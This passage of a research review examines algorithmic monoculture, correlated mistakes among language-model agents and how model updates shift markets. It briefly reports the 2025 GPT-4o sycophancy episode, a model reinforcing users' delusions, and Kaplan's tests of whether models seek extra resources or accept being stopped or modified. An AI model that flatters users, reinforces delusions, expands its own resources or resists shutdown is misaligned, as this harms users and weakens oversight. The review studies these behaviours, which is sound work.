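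The loss comes from the second hire. When the first firm misses the good applicant, a second firm with its own evaluator assesses the remaining applicants independently and hires that person 73 percent of the time. A second firm that shares the vendor's ranking takes the next name on a list that has already put the wrong applicant first, and it hires the good applicant only 69 percent of the time.

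Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, however accurate two firms' own evaluators are, a more accurate algorithm exists that both firms would adopt even though it would leave them jointly worse off. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on the same list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

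The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other models of ranking errors don't. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place in the ranking by drawing from the remaining applicants with probabilities that depend on their quality, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With one other type of error and 15 applicants, a firm can gain by using its rival's ranking instead of an equally accurate one of its own.

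The losses in their worked examples are small. One is about 4 percent, and another, with three firms and four applicants, is the difference between 0.551 and 0.552 per firm. In the three-applicant case above, the loss disappears when the vendor's ranking puts the good applicant first more than about 62 percent of the time.

The model doesn't include updates, but the example suggests one way an update could do harm. Suppose the vendor's ranking starts at φ = 1.9, worse than the firms' own evaluators, so neither firm uses it. An update that raises φ to 2.2 then gives both firms a reason to adopt the ranking, and the chance that either hires the good applicant falls from 88.4 to 87.6 percent. If both firms had already used the ranking, the same update would have helped them. The harm comes from new users adopting the ranking, which would probably take longer than a change in the behavior of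 existing agents.

### When every system fails the same people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, shift the focus from the firms to the applicants. They use the term "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. Their measure is a ratio:

(share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates).

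For example, suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 percent of applicants are wrongly refused by both, and the ratio is 1. If 4 percent are wrongly refused by both, the ratio is 4. If the lenders run the same system on the same applications, they wrongly refuse the same 10 percent, and the ratio is 10.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that systems with common training data or a common base model will fail the same people more often. To test the effect of shared training data, they used German credit records and U.S. census responses. They trained two or three models on each dataset, each to predict something different, such as whether a person has a job or health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples. Training on the same records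 generally produced more homogeneous outcomes, although there were exceptions. Average error rates were almost identical in the two conditions, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

The results for shared base models were mixed. Contrary to the prediction, models trained from scratch on celebrity photographs failed on the same people more often than models built on the image model CLIP. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the photo collection. Among text systems built on the language model RoBERTa, outcomes were most homogeneous when the base model stayed fixed and only a final layer was trained for each task. Another method left 99.92 percent of the parameters unchanged, but its outcomes were about as homogeneous as with full retraining.

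The number of shared parameters is therefore a poor predictor of shared behavior. Agents that differ only in prompts, tools and memory most resemble Bommasani and colleagues' systems with a fixed base model. But those systems performed different tasks, while trading agents on one model often perform the same task, which could make them even more alike.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study when several models trained on one dataset can avoid failing together. Some mistakes depend on random choices during training, so another training run may avoid them. Others come from gaps in the data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual but good qualifications. A random sample of 1,000 records misses this group 37 percent of the time, and every model trained on such a sample may reject its members. Retraining on the same records doesn't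 fix this, but a sample of 5,000 would miss the group less than 1 percent of the time. A provider that trains a new version on different data could create or remove such a gap for all its customers at once.

When the number of openings is fixed, a shared evaluation system can change who gets hired without leaving more people jobless. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the analysis to many firms with a fixed number of openings. Each firm makes offers to applicants whose estimated quality exceeds a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. If the firms evaluate independently, an applicant needs only one high score to get an offer. With many firms, strong applicants almost always get one, so nearly all hires are strong, provided that very large errors are rare enough. If the firms share one evaluation, a single error can keep a strong applicant from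 getting any offer.

Firms therefore do worse with a shared evaluation. But applicants who pass the cutoff at one firm pass it at all of them, so everyone who is hired gets their first choice. The same number of people end up without a job whether firms share an evaluation or use separate ones, because the number of openings doesn't change.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) use this point in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* to argue against the claim that monoculture excludes more people. In their example, three applicants compete for two jobs. A given applicant gets no job in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is one third in both cases.

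They accept that a shared system excludes more people if each firm takes everyone above a fixed score, but they note that separate systems would then create more jobs. That is a good reply for hiring, where firms have a limited number of positions, but a weaker one for lenders or purchasing agents, which might accept every borrower or supplier above a set score. If an update pushed a packaging supplier just below that score, the supplier could lose every customer using the updated model on the same day.

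*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested these predictions with real resumes and 20 language models. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When the firms used 20 different models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) if the firms had chosen at random. If all the firms used the same scores from one model, they would interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75 percent.

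In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person, and the results mostly matched Peng and Garg's theory. When all firms used one model, applicants got jobs they liked better, but firms made worse hires than with a mix of models. Firms did best with recent models from several companies. These models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

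### How many independent agents a correlated population is worth

A formula for the variance of an average connects similarity between agents to the stability of a market. Suppose *N* agents each take an action with variance *v*, and any two agents' actions have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is the sum of all *N*² covariances divided by *N*². Each agent's covariance with itself is *v*, and the other *N*(*N* − 1) covariances are *rv*, so

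Var(average) = [*Nv* + *N*(*N* − 1)*rv*]/*N*² = (1 − *r*)*v*/*N* + *rv*.

The first term shrinks as the number of agents *N* grows, because their individual differences cancel. The second term, *rv*, is the risk floor, the variation that remains however many agents there are.

The average of *n* unrelated agents would have variance *v*/*n*. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for *n* gives the effective number of independent agents:

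*n* = *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

As *N* grows, this number approaches 1/*r*.

| Correlation *r* | Effective number for 10 agents | For 300 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.48 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The third row matches simulated trades by seven language models. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimate a risk floor of 0.010 for these trades, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. With *r* at 0.48, adding agents beyond ten barely reduces the variation.

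Even a weak correlation matters in a large market. In the packaging market, where a typical price change was 3 percent, the typical movement of the average doubles from 0.17 percent at *r* = 0 to 0.35 percent at *r* = 0.01, and reaches 2.1 percent at *r* = 0.48. The formula applies to actions at one moment and to changes over time, but *r* can differ greatly between the two.

### How similar the models' mistakes are

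Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and Hugging Face's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

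The researchers also estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. On Helm, a shared provider added about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On Hugging Face, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. So the evidence that more accurate models make more similar mistakes is more consistent than the evidence on how much the provider matters.

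Models from different providers may still be related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. A hidden link between providers' models would make the concentration index *H* too low.

Forecasts seem to show even closer agreement. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude and at about 0.75 between Gemini and each of the others, averaging 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models work almost like a single forecaster, and notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

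However, Spiro's definition of error inflates this correlation. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the same number is subtracted from both models' forecasts on every question. Suppose half the outcomes are yes and two forecasters guess independently around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Their errors correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8, even though their forecasts are unrelated. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models think alike. Correlating the forecasts separately for questions that ended in yes and questions that ended in no would be more informative.

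Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in powers of ten. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and those of two answers from different models at 0.591. A team of 30 agents was therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent agents when all used one model, and to about 1.7 when they used different models. Averaging the answers of 30 agents on one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 percent.

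This is because each model has a typical answer to each question, and its repeated answers vary around that answer. This variation is independent between agents, so it averages out, but the error in the typical answer remains. Letting the agents debate brought their answers much closer together without reducing that shared error.

Models from the same family were hardly more alike than models from different families. Two models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.833 within a family and 0.825 between families, a difference that could easily be chance. Models of the same generation were somewhat more alike, at 0.871 against 0.824. As with Spiro's correlations, part of the similarity comes from how errors vary with the true answer, since all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. When Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the linear part of that tendency,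 the average correlation between models fell from 0.827 to 0.689. The models were small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and ran without extended reasoning, so the figures may not apply to the models behind most commercial agents.

Models still disagree a good deal on more open-ended tasks. For *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), Jack, Lehman and colleagues, who work for a marketing company, asked OpenAI and Anthropic models for product recommendations. Only about 35 percent of the brands recommended for a request came from both providers' models. Repeating a request to the same model gave an overlap of 50 to 61 percent. Purchasing agents that share a model might therefore choose quite different suppliers, though agents on different models would differ more.

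### What counts as independent

Claims that models agree "too much" need a baseline for how much independent models would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion.

On a test where half the questions are easy and half are hard, two unrelated models might each answer 90 percent of the easy questions and 50 percent of the hard ones correctly, for an overall score of 70 percent. A baseline that uses only overall accuracy predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of questions. The actual figure is 66 percent, because both models do well on the easy half. The extra 8 points come from differences in question difficulty, not from any connection between the models.

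Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. The reanalysis used a statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty and how tempting each wrong answer is. Most of the excess correlation shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation when they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies. If all the models in a sample fail on the same questions, the method attributes those failures to the difficulty of the questions rather than to similarity between the models. A low estimate can therefore mean that the models are independent, or that they are all so alike that the method can't detect their similarity. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough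 baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

This objection has little effect on the risk floor. If 300 agents sell because they all misread the same difficult news report, the price falls whether the report or the models caused the mistake. The size of the fall depends on the raw correlation, as long as that correlation describes the agents' actions and was not inflated as Spiro's was.

This objection is more serious for updates. If two agents make similar mistakes because the questions are hard for any model, there is no reason to expect a new version to change both agents in the same way. If they make similar mistakes because they share a base model, an update to that model could change both together. A single correlation measured at one time is not enough to tell these two causes apart.

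### From acting alike to changing alike

The following illustration extends the risk floor to updates and does not come from the monoculture literature. Let provider *k* serve a share *w*ₖ of the agents, and let its next update shift all their behavior by an amount *S*ₖ, which may be positive or negative. The market average then shifts by the sum of the *w*ₖ*S*ₖ. If the updates are unrelated and equally strong, each with mean zero and variance σ², the variance of the market's shift is

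σ²(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …) = σ²*H*.

If each update typically causes a 3 percent shift, the market average typically moves by 1.6 percent when *H* is 0.28 and by 2.4 percent when *H* is 0.66. The effective number of independent updates is 1/*H*.

Concentration has a much smaller effect on how alike agents act at one moment. Two random agents share a provider with probability *H*, so the average correlation in a large market is *H* times the correlation within a provider plus (1 − *H*) times the correlation between providers. The table uses Fortuna and Bertalanič's 0.906 for the first correlation and 0.591 for the second, on the assumption that each provider serves one model.

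| Concentration index *H* | Effective number of independent agents at one moment | Effective number of independent updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.66 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

If these correlations hold more widely, dividing a market equally among ten providers would do little to stop agents from making the same mistakes, because the providers' models already make similar ones. It would be much more effective at preventing a single update from changing agents' behavior across the whole market.

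This advantage shrinks if providers' updates push behavior in the same direction. If any two updates have correlation ρ, the variance becomes σ²[*H* + ρ(1 − *H*)]. With *H* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of updates falls from 3.3 to 1.5. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so some positive correlation is plausible over a year or more, though the updates would still usually arrive on different days. Differences between agents reduce the variance. If prompts and memories lower the correlation between two agents' changes on the same updated model from 1 to 0.5, the variance of the market's shift falls by about half.

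A shared system can also be diverse internally. Hedden and Raghavan argue that one can combine several different algorithms into a single ensemble that would do at least as well as if separate firms used them, although they are unsure whether this is practical. Suppose all 100 agents in a market use the same ensemble, which takes a majority vote among five providers' models. An update to one model changes nothing when the vote is 5 to 0 or 4 to 1, so shifts are less likely. But when the vote is 3 to 2, one changed vote can reverse the decision of all 100 agents at once, so the shifts that do happen are larger.

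For agents on one model, Fortuna and Bertalanič's data give an idea of how far acting alike and changing alike can diverge. The model's typical error on each question accounts for about 0.906 of the variance in errors, and independent scatter for the other 0.094. Suppose this split is the same for an old and a new version, and let *c* be the correlation between the two versions' typical errors. The true answer cancels when one subtracts an old answer from a new one, so the changes in two agents' answers correlate at

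0.906(1 − *c*)/[0.906(1 − *c*) + 0.094].

The changes correlate at only 0.09 if the new version closely follows the old one (*c* = 0.99), but at 0.62 if the two versions differ as much as two of the 15 models typically did (*c* = 0.83). In both cases, the agents are exactly as alike after the update as before it.

Highly correlated changes may not move the market average either. If an update raises offers for some kinds of packaging and lowers them for others, all the agents may change together on each product while the average price stays the same. To estimate both *c* and the average direction of the change, researchers have to give the old and new versions the same tasks.

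## What measurements of successive model versions show

A comparison of model versions has to separate the effect of the update from the variation in a single version's answers between runs. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8 percent of answers changed for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version, so most of the 27 percent came from the update.

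Many individual answers can change while average accuracy barely moves. On questions from the U.S. medical licensing exam, 27.9 percent of GPT-3.5's answers changed, but its accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points because it corrected nearly as many old mistakes as it made new ones. Other changes were almost all in one direction. GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of the poll questions in March but only 22.1 percent in June, when its usual reply was that it had no personal opinions. Its accuracy on a test of whether numbers are prime fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent because the June version labeled nearly every number composite.

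GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime numbers rose instead, from 49.6 to 76.2 percent, partly because its March version had a similar bias that the June version lost. Models from one provider can change in opposite directions over the same three months.

The size of the change also depends heavily on the task. *ChatLog* (2023) sent ChatGPT's model the same 1,000 questions three times a day. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found on common benchmarks were smaller than 5 percent.

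### Newer models

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four downloadable model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 questions each. From one generation to the next, a score changed by 8.0 points on average, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance alone. The chance figure is rough because it treats answers to the same questions as independent.

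Nineteen of the 40 changes were declines, and the average change, counting declines as negative, was only +2.3 points. On the truthfulness test, Yi gained 11 points in one update while Qwen lost 27 in another. This is some evidence that different companies' updates do not all shift behavior in the same direction, which would make a mix of providers more useful as protection. But the models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and none of the tests resembled bargaining. A downloaded model also stays the same until its user replaces it.

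A hosted model can change without any action by the user. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared results from mid-August and early October 2025 for gpt-5-chat-latest, a name meant to follow the version that ChatGPT currently uses. In 14 conversations of 20 turns, another language model played a user who was open to conspiracy theories or showed early signs of mania. A grading model then scored helpful behavior, such as pushing back, and harmful behavior, such as reinforcing delusions. Harmful behavior outweighed helpful behavior by about ten to one in August, but by October helpful behavior outweighed harmful behavior by a similar margin.

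The August results came from an existing benchmark, Spiral-Bench, so an unnoticed difference between the two tests could have contributed to the reversal. However, both tests also covered chatgpt-4o-latest, an older OpenAI model, and its scores barely moved. A difference in method would probably have affected both models. Most businesses call models under names other than those of these chat versions, so the reversal is weak evidence of how many commercial agents would have changed.

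In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) reports that Naser (2026) traced moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan objects that neither Naser nor the earlier version studies stated how small a change they could detect, and built a test with a stated detection limit. One of its two main question sets measures whether a model declines to expand its own resources, and the other measures whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each set has 30 questions in six wordings.

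Kaplan first compared each model with itself. Two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points on the first set, with an average difference close to zero. Depending on the model and its settings, the test could reliably detect changes of about 3 to 11 points. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness rather than the grading, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better grader would.

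In a smaller study, Chishti and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function on two consecutive days. The first day's version passed all its tests, and the second day's failed one. They suspected an unannounced change on Anthropic's servers, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness could have produced the same result.

### A reported change under a dated name

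A dated model name is supposed to prevent silent changes. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports one under the name gpt-4o-2024-08-06. In this experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among 11 ways of approaching a task, such as working step by step. GPT-4o judged whether the result beat a standard answer, and the agent shifted its weights towards the approaches that won. Liu trained one agent on text tasks and then on visual tasks described in words, and another on the visual tasks alone. The coupling coefficient compares the two agents' final weights:

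γ = ‖*w*(text, then visual) − *w*(visual only)‖ / ‖*w*(visual only)‖.

The measured value is zero if the earlier training on text left no trace. Eight runs in May 2026 gave values from 0.74 to 1.74, averaging 1.176. Eight runs of the same protocol in June all gave exactly zero. Liu concludes that a silent update to the model is the only plausible explanation.

The exact zeros suggest a different explanation. The agents choose their approaches at random, so two agents trained separately should almost never finish with identical weights, whatever the judge prefers. But if the judge's replies never arrived, or the software could not read them, both agents would keep the same starting weights. In a separate test with GPT-4o, Liu got an accuracy of zero and perfectly even weights, and excluded the result as a data artifact.

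Results with other judges show the same all-or-nothing pattern. With Alibaba's qwen-plus, 25 of 30 runs gave zero and the average was 0.187, so the other five must have averaged about 1.1. When the DeepSeek model judged its own answers, 29 of 30 runs gave zero and the remaining one gave about 1.0. Failed runs explain these results better than weaker preferences, which would likely produce many values in between.

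Both GPT-4o batches also went through api2d, a proxy service that passes requests on to the model, and a change there could have caused the difference. On June 27, Liu repeated the experiment under the same model name through another service, DMXAPI, and the coupling returned, averaging 1.25 over five runs. Liu calls this an official replication in one passage but writes in another that none was attempted. A fault in the proxy or the software is a simpler explanation than OpenAI changing the model and then changing it back.

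The gap between the May and June batches is far too large to be chance variation between runs. But all eight runs in a batch shared the same proxy and software, so each batch is closer to one observation than to eight as evidence of what changed between the two months, and more runs of the same kind would not have helped much. The audit is therefore weak evidence that pinned versions change silently. A faulty proxy would still matter to a market, because it could change the behavior of every agent using it on the same day.

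### Two changes that reached many users at once

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) explains that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. Updating the model was not unusual, since the programmer Willison (2025) counted five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since its launch.

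ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began restoring an earlier version on April 28. By the next day it had finished for free users and expected to finish for paying users within hours.

This is the clearest real case of one update shifting a model's behavior in the same direction for a very large number of users. But those users were people in separate conversations, so they had no shared convention for the update to break. An agent that called a dated version through OpenAI's API should not have received the update. Three days is a quick response to a faulty product, but agents that trade every few minutes could abandon a cooperative habit long before the rollback. As in the forecast-sharing market, restoring the old model would not necessarily bring the habit back.

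On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare. The many agents built on these models had to use another model or stop running for those 19 days.

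When a model is withdrawn, the firms using it must all change at the same time, but not necessarily in the same direction. One firm might fall back on an older Claude model, another might switch to OpenAI, and a third might have employees take over. Their price changes could then go in different directions and largely cancel out. If most firms had instead set up the same fallback model, the withdrawal would have shifted their agents in the same direction and made the market more concentrated. When the models returned, each firm could decide when to switch back, so the second change was probably more gradual.

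There is no direct evidence of how either event affected a market of agents. The version studies by Chen, Fan, Kirgis, Kaplan, Liu and their colleagues all used test questions or simulated conversations, and none recorded the prices, offers or trades of deployed agents before and after an update.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues with an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. The agent's answers matched the correct ones 1.2 percent of the time with GPT-4's March version and 37.8 percent of the time with the June version. The March score was low partly because that version often ignored the format that the agent's software required, so the software rejected even correct answers. A small change in how a model words its replies can therefore greatly affect what an agent does.

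### How to measure a correlated shift

The missing measurement is the correlation, across agents with different prompts and tools, between the changes that one update causes. Let *d*ᵢ again be the change in agent *i*'s action, such as its opening price. One suitable measure is

κ = (average of *d*ᵢ*d*ₖ over all pairs of different agents) / (average of *d*ᵢ²).

If all agents change by the same amount, κ is 1. If their changes are unrelated, or half go up and half go down, κ is close to 0. If there are only two agents and they change in opposite directions, κ is negative. An ordinary correlation coefficient would not work because it subtracts the average change first. If every agent cut every price by 3 percent, that subtraction would leave nothing to correlate, even though the average price had fallen by the full 3 percent.

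The measure also gives the size of the market's move. If *D* is the average of *d*ᵢ² and the update reaches *n* agents, then

(average change)² = *D*[1 + (*n* − 1)κ]/*n*,

which has the same form as the risk-floor formula. Take the 150 updated packaging agents and a typical change of 3 percent. Their average price moves by about 0.24 percent if κ is 0, by 1.0 percent if κ is 0.1 and by 2.1 percent if κ is 0.5. Since *s* is 0.5, the average over the whole market moves by half as much.

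Some existing studies happen to include the same model change in two setups, which is enough for a crude estimate of κ.

| Source | What changed | Measure | Change in each setup | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4, March to June 2023 | Accuracy on prime numbers | −32.9 with a request to reason step by step, −8.6 without | 0.49 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4, March to June 2023 | Accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle | −48.4 with the request, +5.0 without | −0.20 |
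| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4, March to June 2023 | Share of programs that pass their tests | −42 as written, +18 after removing extra text | −0.72 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Harmful behavior score per turn | −10.75 through the software interface, −5.14 in the ChatGPT app | 0.78 |
| Kaplan | Qwen, after training on 75% harmful advice | Share of answers that decline extra resources | −30.4 with reasoning off, −1.2 with it on | 0.08 |
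| Kaplan | Qwen, after training on 100% harmful advice | Share of answers that decline extra resources | −42.9 with reasoning off, −12.1 with it on | 0.52 |

The estimates range from strongly negative to strongly positive, and differences in setup explain much of that range. GPT-4's June version had largely stopped following requests to reason step by step, so only deployers whose prompts relied on these requests lost the benefit. The June version also added formatting marks around its programs, which made most of them fail. A deployer whose software removed the marks would have seen an improvement from the same update.

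In the comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, all four harmful behaviors became less intense and all four helpful ones became more intense, both through the API and in the app. OpenAI had been heavily criticized for the harmful behaviors. A change that a provider deliberately trains for may carry over to more deployments than an accidental side effect, though a handful of model pairs is too few to establish this.

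Kaplan found that the effect of further training can depend heavily on whether a model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When 75 percent of the advice was harmful, the difference between the two almost disappeared with reasoning switched on. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, removed about four fifths of it. If some packaging agents had reasoning on to improve their decisions and others had it off to save money, the same update might change only the agents without reasoning. Kaplan's training was an artificial change to a small model, so actual updates may behave differently.

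None of these values can stand in for the κ of a real market. They come from only two setups, and some of the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance. The program test, for instance, had only 50 problems. Accuracy and harmful behavior are also poor substitutes for prices.

### A study that would estimate it

A direct estimate could start with 60 purchasing agents from different firms, each with its own prompt, tools and memory. Researchers would collect 200 real negotiations and stop each one just before the buyer's next offer. Every agent would then make that offer in two sets of five with the old version of its base model and one set of five with the new version, for 180,000 offers in all. Because the negotiations are stopped, the agents can't react to one another, so any difference comes from the update. Offers are numbers, so no grading model is needed.

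The two sets of offers from the old version serve the same purpose as Kaplan's comparison of a model with itself, and should give a κ close to zero. They also show how much random variation adds to the average of *d*ᵢ². Without a correction for this variation, κ would look too small. To check for outside causes, some agents on another provider's unchanged model should make the same offers on the same days. The researchers should call dated versions directly from the provider and keep every raw reply, so they can tell a changed model from a failed request.

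Researchers should calculate κ separately for each negotiation and again from each agent's average change over all 200 negotiations. If an update makes every agent bid more for boxes and less for tape, κ would be high for the separate negotiations but could be near zero for the averages, because the increases and decreases can cancel out. The separate values matter to a supplier that sells only tape, while the value from the averages matters for the overall price level.

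Even this study, with its 60 agents and 200 negotiations, would precisely measure the effect of just one update. It would reveal little about the next update, which might have a different purpose and different side effects. A general estimate would need perhaps ten updates from several providers. Researchers could begin with past updates, as long as the providers still serve both the old and new versions.

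## Experiments with populations of language-model agents in coordination games

Researchers have studied how language-model agents respond to one another by having groups of them play simple games. Nearly all of these experiments keep each agent on the same model throughout, so the effects of an update on these responses have to be inferred. A test with stopped negotiations cannot show those effects.

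### Choosing the same thing or something different

The experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* separates two influences on how similarly agents choose. Agents may have similar habits to begin with ("primary" monoculture), or they may become more or less similar because a game rewards it ("strategic" monoculture).

In a November 2025 experiment, 301 people and 16 language models answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a color or a positive number. One group only had to give a valid answer, a second earned a reward for matching a randomly chosen partner's answer, and a third earned one for giving a different answer. People could win a dollar, while the models' instructions only mentioned a reward. Each model answered every question 50 times under each set of instructions, with no memory between answers. The agreement rate is the chance that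 two answers match.

| Pair of players | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The first column shows how similar habits are, and the changes from it show that both people and models respond to incentives. For example, the number 1 made up 5.8 percent of the models' answers without an incentive and 78.8 percent when matching was rewarded. But copies of one model are much better than people at matching and much worse at giving different answers.

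The models can differ more than they do. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, two copies agreed only 12 percent of the time. Giving the agents different personas, with ages and occupations copied from the human players, brought their choices closer to those of people, but they still chose the same answer more often than people did. Raising the randomness setting made the agents slightly better at choosing different answers but worse at matching.

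These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of a partial update. Suppose half of the agents stay on an old version and half move to a new one, and the two versions differ as much as two of the 16 models picked at random. Half of all random pairs then contain one agent of each version. The success rate falls from 72 to 62.5 percent in the game that rewards matching, and rises from 73 to 82 percent in the game that rewards differing, because the agents have become less alike. Successive versions of one model are probably more similar than this, so both effects would be smaller in practice.

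In games that reward agents for giving different answers, agents risk colliding (giving the same answer) more often when a vendor moves customers from several models to a single one. Agents collide in 27 percent of meetings if they share a model and 9 percent if they don't. If two random agents share a model with a probability of 0.3, a move to a single model therefore raises the collision rate from about 14 percent (0.3 × 27 + 0.7 × 9) to the full 27 percent. The choice of model matters even more. In these games, two copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

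### Conventions among agents that meet repeatedly

The players in that experiment had no shared past, so they had no convention that an update could break. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents develop a convention by playing the naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list, and both gain 100 points if the names match or lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees the results of its last five meetings but is not told that it belongs to a larger group.

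Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten names each settled on a single name. They did so within 15 rounds with three of the four models tested, and took longer with the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose among all 26 letters.

Agents with empty memories chose about equally often between the names Q and M, but groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents settled on M in all 40 runs. The preference appeared only as agents gained experience. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 percent of the time, while an agent that had played the same two rounds in reverse order chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and refer to M as the strong convention and Q as the weak one.

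They then tested how firmly a settled convention holds. They started every agent with a memory full of successful meetings using one name and added a committed minority of agents that always used the other name. The table gives the smallest minority that converted everyone else.

| Model | Runs that settled on M and on Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
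|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 36 and 4 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 and 0 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 and 0 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 and 14 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

In six of the eight cases, the convention survives one committed agent but not a large enough group of them. A shared update could in principle break such a convention even though no single agent could. The thresholds are approximate because the researchers ran each test only ten times, or three times for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory. For the other three models, they counted only conversions within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time. All four models are more than two years old.

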